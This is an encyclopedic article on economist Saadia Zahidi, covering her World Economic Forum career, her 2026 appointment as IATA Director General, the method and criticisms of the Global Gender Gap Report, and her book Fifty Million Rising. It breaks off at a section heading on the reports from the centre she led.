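# Saadia Zahidi: economist, former World Economic Forum Managing Director and head of IATA

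## Education, posts and honours, with dates

Saadia Zahidi (born 1980 in Lahore, Pakistan) is a Pakistani-Swiss economist and the Director General of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the trade body of more than 370 airlines. She took up that post on 1 November 2026, after more than two decades at the World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation that holds the annual Davos meeting. There she helped create a yearly ranking of countries by gender gap, became a Managing Director in 2018 and led the centre that publishes reports on growth, jobs and global risks. She also wrote *Fifty Million Rising* (2018), a book about working women in the Muslim world.

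### The World Economic Forum and its Managing Directors

The World Economic Forum is a non-profit foundation that Klaus Schwab, then a professor of business in Geneva, set up in 1971. Companies pay for most of its work through membership fees. Each January it brings heads of government, chief executives, academics and campaigners to Davos, a ski resort in the Swiss Alps. For the rest of the year its staff convene expert groups and publish reports. The Forum cannot make laws or binding decisions, so any influence it has comes from the people it brings together and from rankings and surveys that newspapers report. Its executive body is the Managing Board, whose members include the Managing Directors. As a Managing Director, Zahidi headed the Centre for the New Economy and Society, which covers growth, jobs, skills, gender parity and global risks, according to the Forum's biography of her. She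 also oversaw the Forum's dealings with universities and think tanks, and its network of expert groups, the Global Future Councils.

Zahidi, a 38-year-old woman, was an unusual figure at the top of the Forum in 2019. About 78 percent of that year's Davos attendees were men, and the average age was 54, according to Arab News' *Saadia Zahidi* (2019), an interview from the eve of the meeting. She agreed that the Forum had "a long way to go" to reach equal attendance, but attributed the imbalance to who runs the world's companies and governments. Women, she said, led only a single-digit percentage of the largest corporations and only a slightly larger share of countries. By those figures, women made up a larger share of Davos attendees, about 22 percent, than of the leaders of the largest corporations. Her defence is fair but incomplete, because the Forum chooses whom it invites.

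### Education

Zahidi grew up in Pakistan. In October 2010 she co-chaired a Harvard conference on gender diversity, where she told the audience that her greatest fear as a child had been having a baby brother (Harvard Gazette, *Seeking a finer balance*). Even at ten she worried that if her parents had a son, they would invest in his education instead of hers, and she understood that they "would be making a very rational choice". In her telling, the parents would be acting on economic incentives rather than prejudice, because a society that favours men would better reward money spent on a son.

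She holds three degrees:

- a BA in economics from Smith College, a women's college in Massachusetts
- an MPhil in international economics from the Graduate Institute in Geneva
- a master's in public administration (MPA) from Harvard, where she studied at the Kennedy School of government

IATA's announcement of her appointment (2026) lists the same three degrees as the Forum and Arab News. None of these sources gives the years, so the degrees are left undated here.

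### Posts at the Forum

Zahidi joined the Forum as an economist in either 2003 or 2004. The better-supported year is 2003, which appears in the career summary that Arab News printed beside its interview with her. Some biographies give 2004. Neither the Forum nor IATA gives the year she started, and IATA's "more than two decades" fits either.

The middle of her career is harder to date. The fullest list of her titles is in a speaker's biography that MIT Technology Review published in 2021 for one of its events. It lists them in order but without years. The table follows that order and adds dates from other sources where available.

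| Date | Post | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Economist | Arab News; 2004 in some biographies |
| 2006 | Head of the Women Leaders Programme | In post that year; start and end open |
| Open | Head of the Gender Parity Programme | First post after economist in MIT Technology Review's list |
| October 2010 | Director of constituents | Her title at the Harvard conference; start and end open |
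| Open | Head of Civil Society | Sequence only |
| Open | Head of Employment and Gender Initiatives | Sequence only |
| Open | Head of Education, Gender, and Work | Sequence only; last title before the centre |
| 2018 | Managing Director, member of the Managing Board | Arab News confirms the board seat by January 2019 |
| By January 2019 | Head of the Centre for the New Economy and Society | Arab News |
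| Open, perhaps after 2021 | Head of the Global Programming Group | Undated in the Forum's biography |
| Open, perhaps after 2021 | Head of the Global Communications Group | Undated in the Forum's biography |
| 1 November 2026 | Director General of IATA | IATA |

Three of these rows are uncertain. "Director of constituents" is not in the 2021 list, so it may be another name for one of the posts there or a title she held alongside one of them. Its place in the table, between gender parity and civil society, is a guess.

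The World Economic Forum says that Zahidi "previously led" its programming and communications groups, but gives no years. MIT Technology Review's list of her posts goes back to her first job as an economist and includes neither role. This suggests that she took them on after 2021, while she was already a Managing Director and head of the centre. The evidence is weak, however, because short biographies leave things out, and this one also omits the Women Leaders Programme.

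What changed in 2018 is clearer. Until then Zahidi had worked mostly on gender, employment and education. That year, Arab News reported, the Forum widened her role to take in what it called "new economics", meaning the effect of digital technology on how economies work. In October 2018 she led a study group on the subject at a Forum meeting in Dubai, and a white paper followed. It put four questions:

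1. Does economic value need a new definition, when measures such as gross domestic product miss things like the free knowledge on Wikipedia?
2. Should governments do something about the market power that large online platforms build up?
3. Do policymakers need practical measures to create jobs as automation changes the work people do?
4. What should replace social insurance that depends on a stable employment contract, as fewer people have one?

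The new job was much broader than her earlier work, which was close to the last two but far from the first two.

IATA credits her with founding the centre. The Forum's own biography describes her as head of the centre and uses "founded" only for several of the report series published under her.

Some accounts also call Zahidi the youngest person ever to become a Managing Director of the Forum. This is plausible, since she was 37 or 38 at the time, but the evidence is thin. The American broadcaster CNBC titled a September 2021 interview with her "How WEF's youngest executive overcame imposter syndrome", but that compares her only with the Forum's executives in 2021, not with earlier Managing Directors when they took office. Neither the Forum nor IATA includes the claim in her biography, where one would expect to find it. A list of past Managing Directors with their dates of birth would settle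 the question, but until someone compiles one, the record supports only "among the youngest".

### Honours and advisory posts

The BBC put Zahidi on its 100 Women list in 2013 and 2014. Her MIT Technology Review biography gives both years; the one on the Forum's website mentions the honour without a date. Her other prizes were all for *Fifty Million Rising*, first as a proposal and then as a finished book.

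She has also sat on the United Nations Secretary-General's panel on women's economic empowerment and the European Space Agency's High-Level Advisory Group on human and robotic space exploration. IATA and the Forum list both roles without years. The space group was outside her field, but it is the closest her record comes to aerospace before 2026.

### Director General of IATA

IATA's members carry about 85 percent of the world's air traffic. The association lobbies governments for them, but much of its work is running the systems through which travel agents and airlines pay one another, writing standards for tickets and dangerous cargo, and auditing airlines' safety. Its top post fell vacant in 2026 because Willie Walsh, Director General since 2021, left to run the Indian airline IndiGo. IndiGo's network had broken down in early December 2025, and its chief executive, Pieter Elbers, resigned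 on 10 March 2026 after the regulatory and political fallout. Aviation Week's *IndiGo Names IATA’s Willie Walsh As Airline’s Next CEO* reports the appointment of Walsh, a former head of British Airways, to replace him.

On 23 July 2026 IATA announced that its board had chosen Zahidi to succeed him. She would be the ninth Director General and the first woman in the post. Walsh was to leave on 31 July and Zahidi to start on 1 November, so the board asked Sandrine Le Borgne, the association's chief financial officer, to fill the three months between. The handover kept to that timetable. Le Borgne (2026), in *WFS-WPS 2026 Opening Speech*, was still speaking as Interim Director General at an IATA symposium in Macao in late October, days before Zahidi took over. (A date of 2018 for the IATA post, which turns up online, is a mistake. That is the year she became a Managing Director at the Forum.)

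Roberto Alvo, who chairs IATA's board and is chief executive of LATAM Airlines Group, gave the board's reasons for choosing Zahidi. He said that technology and geopolitics will reshape the industry and that she has the skills to explain what airlines need. Airways, an aviation magazine, took this to mean a stronger voice with governments. Alvo also said that she would build on IATA's "well-established technical, financial, and data capabilities". He seems to have expected an objection, and his answer suggests that the staff already know about aviation and the board wanted someone who could talk to the outside world.

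Skift's *IATA Makes Surprise Pick for New Leader, Skips Airline Veterans* called the appointment a gamble on whether airlines will follow an economist who has never run one. It added that Walsh was an unusually effective public advocate whom any successor would have struggled to match. Reuters' *Airline group IATA taps World Economic Forum's Zahidi as new chief* also described her as an outsider in an organisation whose leaders have mostly been former airline chiefs and board members.

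IATA's history partly supports this. According to IATA's list of its past leaders, Günter Eser, who came from Lufthansa and took over in 1985, was the first in a series of airline executives, and every Director General from then until Walsh had a background in the business. Sir William Hildred, who led the association from 1946 to 1966, came from the British civil service, but he knew the field because he had run its civil aviation office. The real precedent is his successor, Knut Hammarskjöld, a Swedish diplomat who came from the European Free Trade Association and stayed until 1984. He reorganised the way IATA coordinated fares when governments began to open up their markets, and in 1972 he launched the first version of the payment system that travel agents and airlines still use.

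An outsider can do the job, as Hammarskjöld did for 18 years, but it is less certain how much that should reassure the board. Governments then had a large say over fares and routes, and a diplomat was a natural choice to deal with them. The airline executives who came later often had to push IATA's own members to do things they resisted. Giovanni Bisignani, who had worked at Alitalia, made IATA's safety audit a condition of membership, and a leader who has worked at an airline probably finds it easier to ask that of airlines. Zahidi's experience suits the post rather well if Alvo is right that geopolitics is now the main problem, but Skift's doubt is more serious if the hard part turns out to be getting more than 370 competitors to agree on something expensive.

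Airlines have promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2050, but Reuters reported that shortages of efficient new aircraft and green jet fuel had put the goal at risk. Fighting in the Middle East had also driven oil above $100 a barrel. In January 2026, while still at the Forum, Zahidi said on a Forum podcast that leaders were moving environmental risks down their list of priorities in favour of trade and geopolitics, which she found "concerning" but "to some extent understandable". She now represents airlines, which face a similar conflict between immediate fuel costs and their 2050 climate target.

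Her stated priorities do not yet show how she will handle it. In the July announcement, Zahidi called aviation "critical infrastructure" for growth, trade and jobs, and said that IATA's role was to bring the industry together through standards, services and advocacy. She wanted aviation to embrace innovation, become more resilient and grow sustainably. She said her top priority would be to work with IATA's staff and the industry "to build aviation's future together". Few airlines would object to any of this, and it commits her to no target or policy, as is usually the case with statements made three months before starting a job.

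At the end of her first month as head of IATA, its *Air Passenger Demand Falls 0.3% in October* (2026) reported a third consecutive monthly decline in worldwide passenger demand, which it attributed to the Middle East and North America.

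## The Global Gender Gap Report: its origin, method and critics

Zahidi's best-known work at the Forum is the Global Gender Gap Report, a yearly ranking of countries by how close women are to men in work, education, health and politics. The report began as joint work, and several people senior to her contributed to it, so some accounts overstate her role by calling her its founder.

### Who created the report

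Zahidi and Augusto Lopez-Claros, the Forum's chief economist, published the first version in May 2005. *Women's Empowerment* (Lopez-Claros and Zahidi, 2005) ranked 58 countries, with Sweden first and Egypt last. It scored them from 1 to 7 in five areas: economic participation, economic opportunity, political empowerment, education, and health and well-being. The scores combined official statistics with the Forum's Executive Opinion Survey, in which business leaders rate conditions in their own country. The survey covered subjects missing from the statistics, such as whether the government provided childcare and whether maternity laws put employers off hiring women.

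A year later, *The Global Gender Gap Report 2006* (Hausmann, Tyson and Zahidi, 2006) replaced this with a new index of 115 countries, and the Forum has kept the method ever since. Ricardo Hausmann directed a development research centre at Harvard, and Laura Tyson was dean of London Business School. Fiona Greig of Harvard also co-wrote the chapter on the method, though her name is not on the title page. In the preface, Klaus Schwab thanked two other Forum staff, Richard Samans and Fiona Paua, for leading the project.

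"Co-creator" is therefore about right. Only Zahidi is named on the title pages of both the 2005 study and the 2006 report, but neither shows which ideas were hers. Her role had changed by the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025). She signed its preface alone, as Managing Director, and thanked Silja Baller, Yanjun Guo and Kim Piaget for leading the work.

The Global Gender Gap Report 2006 changed the method as well as the number of countries. It measured gaps between women and men, regardless of the level of either. It counted only outcomes, such as how many managers are women, and left out policies, such as the length of maternity leave.

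France shows how much this mattered, falling from 13th of 58 countries in 2005 to 70th of 115 in 2006. The newly added countries explain part of the fall, but France also dropped behind countries it had beaten. It went from four places ahead of the United States to 47 places behind. The likely reason is that the 2005 study gave credit for maternity leave and public childcare, which France provides generously. On the new index, France tied for first in education and health but came 88th in economic participation.

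### How the index works

The index has 14 indicators in four areas. The table gives the weights that Hausmann and colleagues set in 2006.

| Area | Indicator, women relative to men | Weight within the area |
|---|---|---|
| Economic participation and opportunity | Labour force participation rate | 0.199 |
| | Wage equality for similar work (survey of executives) | 0.310 |
| | Estimated earned income | 0.221 |
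| | Legislators, senior officials and managers | 0.149 |
| | Professional and technical workers | 0.121 |
| Educational attainment | Literacy | 0.191 |
| | Primary enrolment | 0.459 |
| | Secondary enrolment | 0.230 |
| | Enrolment in higher education | 0.121 |
| Health and survival | Sex ratio at birth | 0.693 |
| | Healthy life expectancy | 0.307 |
| Political empowerment | Seats in parliament | 0.310 |
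| | Ministers | 0.247 |
| | Years with a female head of state or government, last 50 years | 0.443 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the figure for women by the figure for men.
2. Cap the ratio at parity, which is 1 for most indicators. A country with 150 female students for every 100 male ones scores 1, not 1.5.
3. Take the weighted average of the ratios within each area.
4. Take the plain average of the four areas. A result of 0.75 means that the country has closed 75% of its gender gap.

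The weights in step 3 are inversely proportional to each indicator's standard deviation, a measure of how much countries differ on it. Without these weights, the indicators with the widest differences would dominate the average. In 2006 the standard deviation was 0.060 for primary enrolment and 0.228 for higher education, so a gap in primary schooling lowers a country's score almost four times as much as an equal gap at university.

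The United States shows how much a few cabinet appointments can change a country's score. On 1 January 2025 women held 40% of ministerial posts there, a ratio of 40/60, or 0.667. A year earlier they held 33.3%, a ratio of 0.5. The rise of 0.167, multiplied by the indicator's weight of 0.247, adds 0.041 to the political score. Politics is a quarter of the index, so the overall score rises by 0.010, or one percentage point. The country's total gain that year was also one point, according to the World Economic Forum's *Benchmarking gender gaps, 2025* (2025), which names ministers as the main cause. The world average takes about four years to rise by that much.

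### Why a poor country can outrank a rich one

Namibia ranked 8th in 2025 and the United States 42nd. The index can produce such results partly because it measures gaps between women and men rather than absolute levels. A country where 40% of girls and 40% of boys attend secondary school scores 1 on that indicator, while a country where 90% of girls and 95% of boys attend scores 0.95.

Politics is the other reason. In 2006 Sri Lanka came 13th, just ahead of Canada, even though it was far behind on the economy. (The political scores here follow from the other figures that Hausmann and colleagues published.)

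| Area | Sri Lanka | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Economic participation and opportunity | 0.545 | 0.730 |
| Educational attainment | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Health and survival | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| Political empowerment | 0.365 | 0.159 |
| Overall | 0.720 | 0.717 |

Women had led Sri Lanka for long stretches of the previous 50 years, while Canada's only female prime minister had served about four months. Time under a female leader has the largest weight of the political indicators, and Sri Lanka's advantage on it was enough to cancel out Canada's lead in women's work and pay.

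This points to a weakness in step 4. Health scores barely differ between countries, and the lowest in 2025 was 93.4%. Political scores ranged from 0.6% in Vanuatu to 95.4% in Iceland. In a plain average, the area with the widest differences has the most influence on the ranking. The Global Gender Gap Report 2006 gave this reason for weighting the indicators within each area, but did not apply the same reasoning to the areas themselves.

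### The 2026 results and the years to parity

The World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) came out on 16 September, about six weeks before Zahidi started at IATA. According to Gibson's *20 years on and gender gap parity is fracturing* (2026), the report covers 145 economies, which together have closed 69.2% of the gender gap, up 0.4 points in a year. Iceland ranked first for the 17th year running, with 93% of its gap closed, followed by Finland, Norway, Namibia and the United Kingdom. The widest gaps were in politics (22.1% closed) and the economy (61.7%).

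Politics has also changed the most since 2006. That year there was one female minister for every 8.1 male ministers, and now there is one for every 4.3. But the political score is lower than in 2016, and it fell another 0.4 points in the past year.

The figure that newspapers quote most is the time left until full parity, which the 2026 edition puts at 120 years. It comes from a straight line:

years to parity = (100 − current score) ÷ average yearly gain since 2006

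The Forum estimates the time to parity using only countries that have been in every edition. In 2025 there were 100 of them, and their score had risen by 4.8 points over 19 editions, or 0.25 points a year, to 69.0%. At that rate, the remaining 31 points would take 123 years. For 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Gender Parity Still 120 Years Away* (2026) gives a rise from 64.2% to 69.4% among 97 countries. The same calculation gives about 118 years, close to the published 120.

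Small changes in the score move this estimate a lot, because a lower score means both a larger gap left to close and a slower average rate of progress. If the 2025 score had been just 0.4 points lower, the estimate would have been about 136 years instead of 123. The group of countries also changes slightly between editions. As a result, the estimate went from 108 years in the 2018 report to 134 in 2024, the latter according to Lewis Silkin's *Global Gender Parity Gap Report 2024* (2024). It then fell by 11 years in a single edition, although women's lives did not change that dramatically in either period.

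A more basic problem with the straight-line projection is that no area can score above 100%, so the average cannot reach 100% until every area does. The Forum estimated in 2025 that politics would need 162 years. After 123 years at the same pace, politics would score about 82%, and the overall gap would still be open. The health score has fallen slightly since 2006, so on a straight line it would never reach 100%. "120 years" is best read as a vivid way of saying that the overall score rises by about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

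The United Nations' *Gender equality woefully off track, new UN report reveals* (2026), published two days after the Forum's report, used a different measure and put gender equality 171 years away.

### The "202 years" and the pay gap

In its January 2019 interview with Zahidi, Arab News described the gender gap as the difference in pay and conditions between men and women doing roughly the same job. It said women earned 63 percent of men's wages for the same work and that closing this gap would take 202 years.

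The 2018 report estimated that the economic gender gap would take 202 years to close, and the gap across all four areas 108 years. The economic measure covers pay, but also how many women work and how many reach senior posts, so it is wrong to read either figure as a forecast for equal pay.

The 63 percent is doubtful too, because neither of the index's two pay indicators records what men and women earn for the same job. One is the survey question, in which executives rate wage equality in their country from 1 to 7. If the 63 percent came from there, it summarises executives' opinions. The other, estimated earned income, depends on both wages and the number of women who work. Where a country has no wage data, the Forum assumes that women earn 75% of what men do.

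The confusion continued after the 2018 report. In *We're Still 120 Years From Gender Pay Equality*, Cox (2026) presented the latest overall estimate as an estimate for pay, although the index also covers schooling, health and representation in parliament.

### Criticisms and replies

The sharpest objection is that the cap at parity hides the ways in which men are worse off. In 2025 women were more likely than men to enter higher education in 109 of the 148 economies, including every one in Europe and Northern America, and the report counts all 109 as equal on this measure.

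For healthy life expectancy, the index sets parity at a female-to-male ratio of 1.06 rather than 1, on the assumption that women naturally live longer. If men can expect 66 healthy years, women need about 70 for the index to show parity. If both can expect 66, the index records a gap to women's disadvantage. Women still had the longer healthy life expectancy in 130 economies in 2025, but their lead has shrunk in most countries since 2006, which the index treats as a move away from parity.

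The psychologists Gijsbert Stoet and David Geary proposed an alternative in *A Simplified Approach to Measuring National Gender Inequality* (2019). Their index averages gaps in basic education, healthy life expectancy and life satisfaction, which matter to nearly everyone, and counts disadvantages to men as well as women. They found men worse off in 91 of 134 countries and women worse off in the other 43.

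Hausmann and colleagues had considered a two-sided scale in 2006, but chose the one-sided version because they wanted to measure how close women were to catching up with men, not who was "winning". That is a reasonable aim, but calling the result "gender equality" is misleading, since a country where men have fallen far behind can get a perfect score. Stoet and Geary's result depends just as much on what they chose to count. Their index leaves out pay, senior jobs and political power, where women are furthest behind, and a third of it is life expectancy, where men usually do worse. Their figures are good evidence that the Forum's index misses something, but weaker evidence that men are the disadvantaged sex in most countries.

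A second criticism is that ratios don't measure how well anyone lives. The Forum's own 2025 country notes include examples. Egypt moved closer to parity in literacy only because men's literacy fell by more than women's. In Pakistan, part of the improvement in educational parity came from fewer men going to university. India moved closer to parity in healthy life expectancy even though it fell for both sexes.

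The Global Gender Gap Report 2006 ignored levels on purpose. Rich countries have more schools and hospitals for everybody, so an index that rewarded levels would mostly show which countries are rich. The United Nations already had such an index, the Gender-related Development Index, which rose both when gaps narrowed and when life improved for everyone. This is a good reason to ignore levels when ranking countries, but it does not help with changes over time, where a higher score can mean that women have gained or that men have lost, and only the underlying figures show which.

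Elisabeth Prügl and Jacqui True focused less on the formula than on the reasons organisations like the Forum give for wanting equality. In *Equality Means Business?* (2014), they studied partnerships between companies and public bodies, including the Forum's gender programme, and argued that the business case narrows what equality means. If women's advancement has to be justified by growth or profit, measures that produce neither become hard to defend.

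The Forum has relied on the economic case for gender parity. In 2005 Lopez-Claros and Zahidi warned that countries which neglect women's potential are "misallocating their human resources". In her preface to the 2025 report, Zahidi called parity "both a principle and a strategy" but argued mostly for it as a strategy. In 2026 she again described parity as a foundation for growth and competitiveness.

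Her own view seems to be broader. She told Arab News in 2019 that "you shouldn't really need a business case", because there is also a clear moral argument. Someone can believe the moral argument is enough and still use the economic one with executives who want it. The risk is that people persuaded by growth figures will have no reason to keep supporting gender parity if those figures are disappointing.

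The criticism that the index is too narrow is harder to answer in the case of unpaid care. In the same interview, Zahidi named automation and women's responsibility for children, older relatives and the home as the two main reasons why progress had stalled. The 2025 report lists time spent on unpaid work as background information but does not count it towards the score. This may be because the index scores outcomes rather than causes, though hours of unpaid work are surely an outcome too.

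The index's formula can also be used to check her claim that attendance at Davos reflects who leads the world. The 2019 meeting was 22% women, a ratio of women to men of about 0.28. In the 2026 report the ratio is about 0.23 for government ministers and roughly 0.33 for members of parliament, so Davos did look much like the world's political leadership. But the index measures countries against parity rather than against each other, and by that standard Davos was about 28% of the way to parity.

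## Fifty Million Rising: the book on working women in the Muslim world

Zahidi told Goldman Sachs in an interview that her book grew out of wanting to know why Muslim-majority countries kept ranking at the bottom of the Global Gender Gap Index. Yet some of these countries were changing fast. In a 2018 CNBC report, transcribed by the language-learning site VoiceTube, she said Saudi Arabia had closed more of its economic gender gap over the previous decade than any other country.

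### From proposal to book

In May 2014 the consultancy McKinsey became the Financial Times' partner in its yearly business book award. The two added a second prize, for a book proposal on an emerging business theme, as Cader reported in *FT's Business Book Prize Teams with McKinsey* (2014). They named it the Bracken Bower Prize, after a former chairman of the newspaper and a former head of McKinsey. It was worth £15,000 and open to writers under 35.

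Zahidi won the first Bracken Bower Prize in November 2014 with a proposal called "Womenomics in the Muslim World". Her starting point, according to McKinsey's *A win for women in the Muslim world*, was that more women than men went to university in many Muslim communities, but women were still expected by custom to look after the home. Beattie's Book Blog's *Inaugural Bracken Bower Prize winner Saadia Zahidi to be published* reported in September 2015 that the prize had drawn 120 entries from 33 countries and that Nation Books had bought her book.

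*Fifty Million Rising* came out on 30 January 2018. Later that year the Financial Times and McKinsey longlisted it for their main award, the Business Book of the Year. The book's proposal had won the Bracken Bower Prize four years before the longlisting. The Forum's biography of Zahidi conflates the two honours and credits the prize to the book itself.

### Who the fifty million are

The title refers to an increase of fifty million in the number of working women in 30 Muslim-majority countries between about 2000 and 2015. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *Fifty Million Rising*, Zahidi chose countries where at least 60% of citizens are Muslim, the population is over one million and average income is at least $1,025 a year. They include rich Gulf states, Turkey, Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The reviewer also lists Afghanistan, Mali and Niger, probably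 by mistake, since all three were too poor to qualify.

She told Goldman Sachs that the number rose from about 105 million to 155 million. Elsewhere she rounded the starting figure to 100 million. Three details affect what the total means:

- It counts women by country, not by religion. It takes in Malaysia's many non-Muslim women and leaves out Muslim women in India and Nigeria.
- It is a net figure. Some women retired or stopped working over those 15 years, so more than fifty million must have started.
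- She describes the same women as "working" and as part of the "workforce", a term that usually includes people looking for a job. If she used workforce data, fewer than 155 million had one.

The headline figure also changed as the book developed. Her earlier McKinsey article, *Women in the Muslim world taking the fast track to change*, put the increase at nearly 40 million in ten years, including 9 million in the Arab world, 8 million in Indonesia and 7 million each in Pakistan and Bangladesh. A publisher's synopsis on the website of the bookseller Blackwell's gives nearly 50 million in ten years. The finished book gives 50 million in about fifteen years, the slowest pace of the three.

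In *Working Muslim women are a trillion-dollar market* (2018), Zahidi wrote that working women were 30% of the 450 million women in these economies. That percentage looks wrong, because 155 million working women would be 34%. She may have confused the share of women who work with women's share of all workers. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The revolution of Muslim women* gives 342 million working men alongside the 155 million women, which makes women 31% of all workers.

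### Why more women went to work

Zahidi's central claim is that "economics trumps culture", meaning that families change their views on women's work once a second income is worth enough to them. She gives several reasons why this began to happen around 2000.

The first is education. In Indonesia the share of women going to university rose from 2% in 1970 to nearly 33%, overtaking men, who went from 4% to 29%. In Saudi Arabia about half of university-age women attended, a higher proportion than in China or Brazil. In her account, having fewer children also freed women from years of infant care (Kirkus Reviews, 2017). Young urban couples could no longer afford the life they wanted on one salary. Technology let women sell goods from home, find customers online and get safe rides to work.

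Norms changed too, though Zahidi treats this more as a result than a cause. According to PakAlumni's *Pakistan's Saadia Zahidi Leads World Economic Forum's Gender Parity Effort*, she recalls her father suggesting that her sister could become a pilot, because the Pakistan Air Force had just begun to train women. His ambitions for his daughters grew as employers opened jobs to women.

Her figures fit some of these causes better than others. Education alone cannot be enough to get women into work, since only 21% of Saudi women were in the labour force when half of young Saudi women were at university. The rate in Kazakhstan was 74%, largely because Soviet governments had brought women into work decades earlier.

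Technology is the weakest of the explanations, although Zahidi called it "the real driving force" in *Working women transforming the Muslim world*. Two of her examples there, the ride services Careem and Ladyjek, started in 2012 and 2015, too late to explain much of an increase that began in 2000. They may matter more for later years.

### The women in the book

Zahidi interviewed 200 women in 16 countries. One, also named Saadia, works at a McDonald's in Rawalpindi, in northern Pakistan. She is probably the employee who, according to the publisher of *Fifty Million Rising*, rose to manager. McDonald's in Pakistan had set out to hire educated women from lower-income families, according to the blog Leadership People Results (2015), which summarised an article by Zahidi. The company offered a safe workplace and transport to and from work, and families that might have refused gradually accepted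 the job.

Even when a company provided a van and a safe kitchen, some parents still disapproved of their daughters working there. Ellick's *Necessity pushes Pakistani women into jobs and peril* describes Rabia Sultana, a 21-year-old cashier at a McDonald's in Karachi, whose family stopped speaking to her when she took the job.

In Cairo Zahidi met Mozah, a widow who runs a catering business from home with her daughter, against her son's wishes. Fifty Million Rising also profiles Sara, a Pakistani doctor who founded a telemedicine start-up. Zahidi's articles describe a Pakistani company of this kind, doctHERS, which connects rural patients by video with qualified doctors who have become housewives, so that the doctors can practise from home.

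Zahidi calls this sort of compromise the "Third Way": men allow women to study and work, and women keep their traditional role at home. She thinks it is the most sustainable route for poorer and more conservative families because society can absorb the pace of change. The burden falls mostly on women. In Turkey, by her figures, they do nearly three times as much unpaid work as men, and professional women often manage only by hiring poorer women to do the housework.

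The portraits show how women overcame these obstacles, but not how often others failed. Zahidi acknowledges that she chose to write about a segment of women for whom the economic story was largely positive.

### How much of the increase is population growth

The number of working women can rise because there are more women or because a larger share of them work. Only a rise in that share is evidence that families and employers have changed their minds about women working.

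In Pakistan, population growth accounts for part of the rise in working women. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the country had 4 million working women in 1990, out of a population of 107 million. The population then doubled while the number of working women quadrupled, to about 16 million. Population growth alone would have brought the number to 8 million. The other 8 million came from an increase in the share of women who work, which roughly doubled.

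Doing the same calculation for all 30 countries requires the number of adult women in 2000, which Zahidi's published summaries do not give. The table uses three assumed growth rates, starts from 105 million working women, and treats her figure of 450 million as the number of adult women in 2015.

| Assumed growth in adult women, 2000–2015 | Share working in 2000 | Share working in 2015 | Increase from population growth | Increase from a larger share working |
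|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29% | 34% | 26 million | 24 million |
| 35% | 32% | 34% | 37 million | 13 million |
| 45% | 34% | 34% | 47 million | 3 million |

The middle row is probably closest, because growth of about 2% a year is a reasonable guess for countries with such young populations. Over 15 years that compounds to 35%, so population growth would account for almost three quarters of the fifty million. If the starting figure were 100 million working women instead of 105 million, the share would be a little under two thirds.

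The effect is even stronger worldwide. Women's labour force participation has hardly changed since 1990, according to the World Bank's *Gender and Jobs*, although the number of working women has grown enormously. A rise of two or three points in Zahidi's 30 countries is therefore larger than the global change, but it is hard to call it a "tsunami", as she does.

Her point about spending power still holds, because a company selling to working women cares how many there are, whatever the reason. She put their combined earnings at nearly $1 trillion a year, or about $6,500 each.

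Her estimate that equal participation could raise these countries' income by $5.7 trillion is much harder to believe. Matching the number of working men would take about 187 million more working women, so each would have to add about $30,000 a year, almost five times what working women earned on average. Workers produce more than they are paid, and the income and earnings figures may use different price levels, but those reasons would have to explain a very large gap.

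She also forecast in the CNBC report that the next fifty million would take only seven years. That would require the number of working women to grow by about 4% a year, up from 2.6%. If the adult population kept growing at 2%, the share of women working would need to reach about 40% by 2025.

### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews called it "well-documented and fresh" and found no real fault. Sheema Khan, in The Globe and Mail, praised its "clear-eyed analysis" for undercutting stereotypes about Muslim women, and thought the changes it describes might bring a new golden age of Islam. John Waterbury, in Foreign Affairs, called it lucid and read it as the story of an "inexorable march forward". The publisher quotes the last two reviews in its publicity, which would probably leave out any criticisms they made.

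The New York Journal of Books review was more critical. The reviewer found the portraits vivid but the later chapters scattered, with anecdotes from too many countries, and wanted more about how men reacted. The reviewer also suggested following several women at different income levels in one country. That would have helped with the main weakness of the portraits, since readers could have compared a manager with a cleaner under the same laws and customs. Publishers Weekly's 2017 review described Zahidi as more comfortable with economic indicators than with the everyday lives of women trying to balance feminism and tradition.

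None of these reviews separates population growth from participation. Waterbury also went further than Zahidi by calling the change "inexorable", whereas she called it "exponential, but not inevitable". The Elcano Royal Institute said war in Syria and conservative opposition could stop it.

### "Stalled": her remarks in 2019 and what followed

A year after the book came out, Zahidi sounded less hopeful. "The overall picture is that gender equality has stalled," she told Arab News in January 2019. She was talking about the Forum's worldwide figures, so she was not retracting what she had written about 30 countries. But she had become more pessimistic about technology, which the book had described as opening up work for women. She now said that automation was hurting women in service jobs, especially in the emerging world, at least as much as men in factories, and that many female graduates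 lacked digital skills.

Arab News also reported her views on Saudi Arabia's guardianship laws, which gave a male relative authority over many of a woman's decisions. Around 2018 a woman needed his permission to marry, travel, open a bank account or get a job, according to the Synergia Foundation's *The trillion-dollar market*. In 2017 King Salman had ordered government agencies to stop asking for a guardian's consent unless a specific rule required it. Zahidi called the laws "an additional barrier" that women face and men do not. She said a woman might be unable to get to work because there was no transport or because one person had not given permission. She said it was unsurprising that more people were questioning whether the laws were viable, but did not call for their abolition in the interview.

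That August the Saudi government let women over 21 obtain passports and travel abroad without a guardian's consent. Saudi women's labour force participation rate rose from about a fifth in 2018 to about a third in the early 2020s. Over the same period Pakistan's rate stayed between a fifth and a quarter, while Egypt's fell well below its mid-2010s level of a little over a fifth. Saudi Arabia has too few people to make up the difference. Its rise added only one or two million women to the workforce, so Zahidi's forecast of another fifty million by 2025 was probably far too high.

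The Saudi figures support her argument only in part. Families there needed more income after oil prices fell in 2014, but the state was also removing legal barriers and pressing companies to hire citizens, so economic need did not have to overcome cultural norms by itself. Egypt fits her argument less well. Nearly as many women as men attended university there, the number of female technology entrepreneurs was growing, and inflation after 2016 made a second income more valuable, yet a smaller share of women worked.

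## Reports on jobs, global risks and AI from the centre she led

From 2018 Zahidi's job covered more than the gender rankings. The Centre for the New Economy and Society, which she headed until she left for IATA, also published the Forum's forecasts of which jobs will grow and shrink, and its yearly ranking of the world's risks. Newspapers often quote both as predictions about AI, although most of the job changes and risks they cover have other causes.

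### The centre and its four questions

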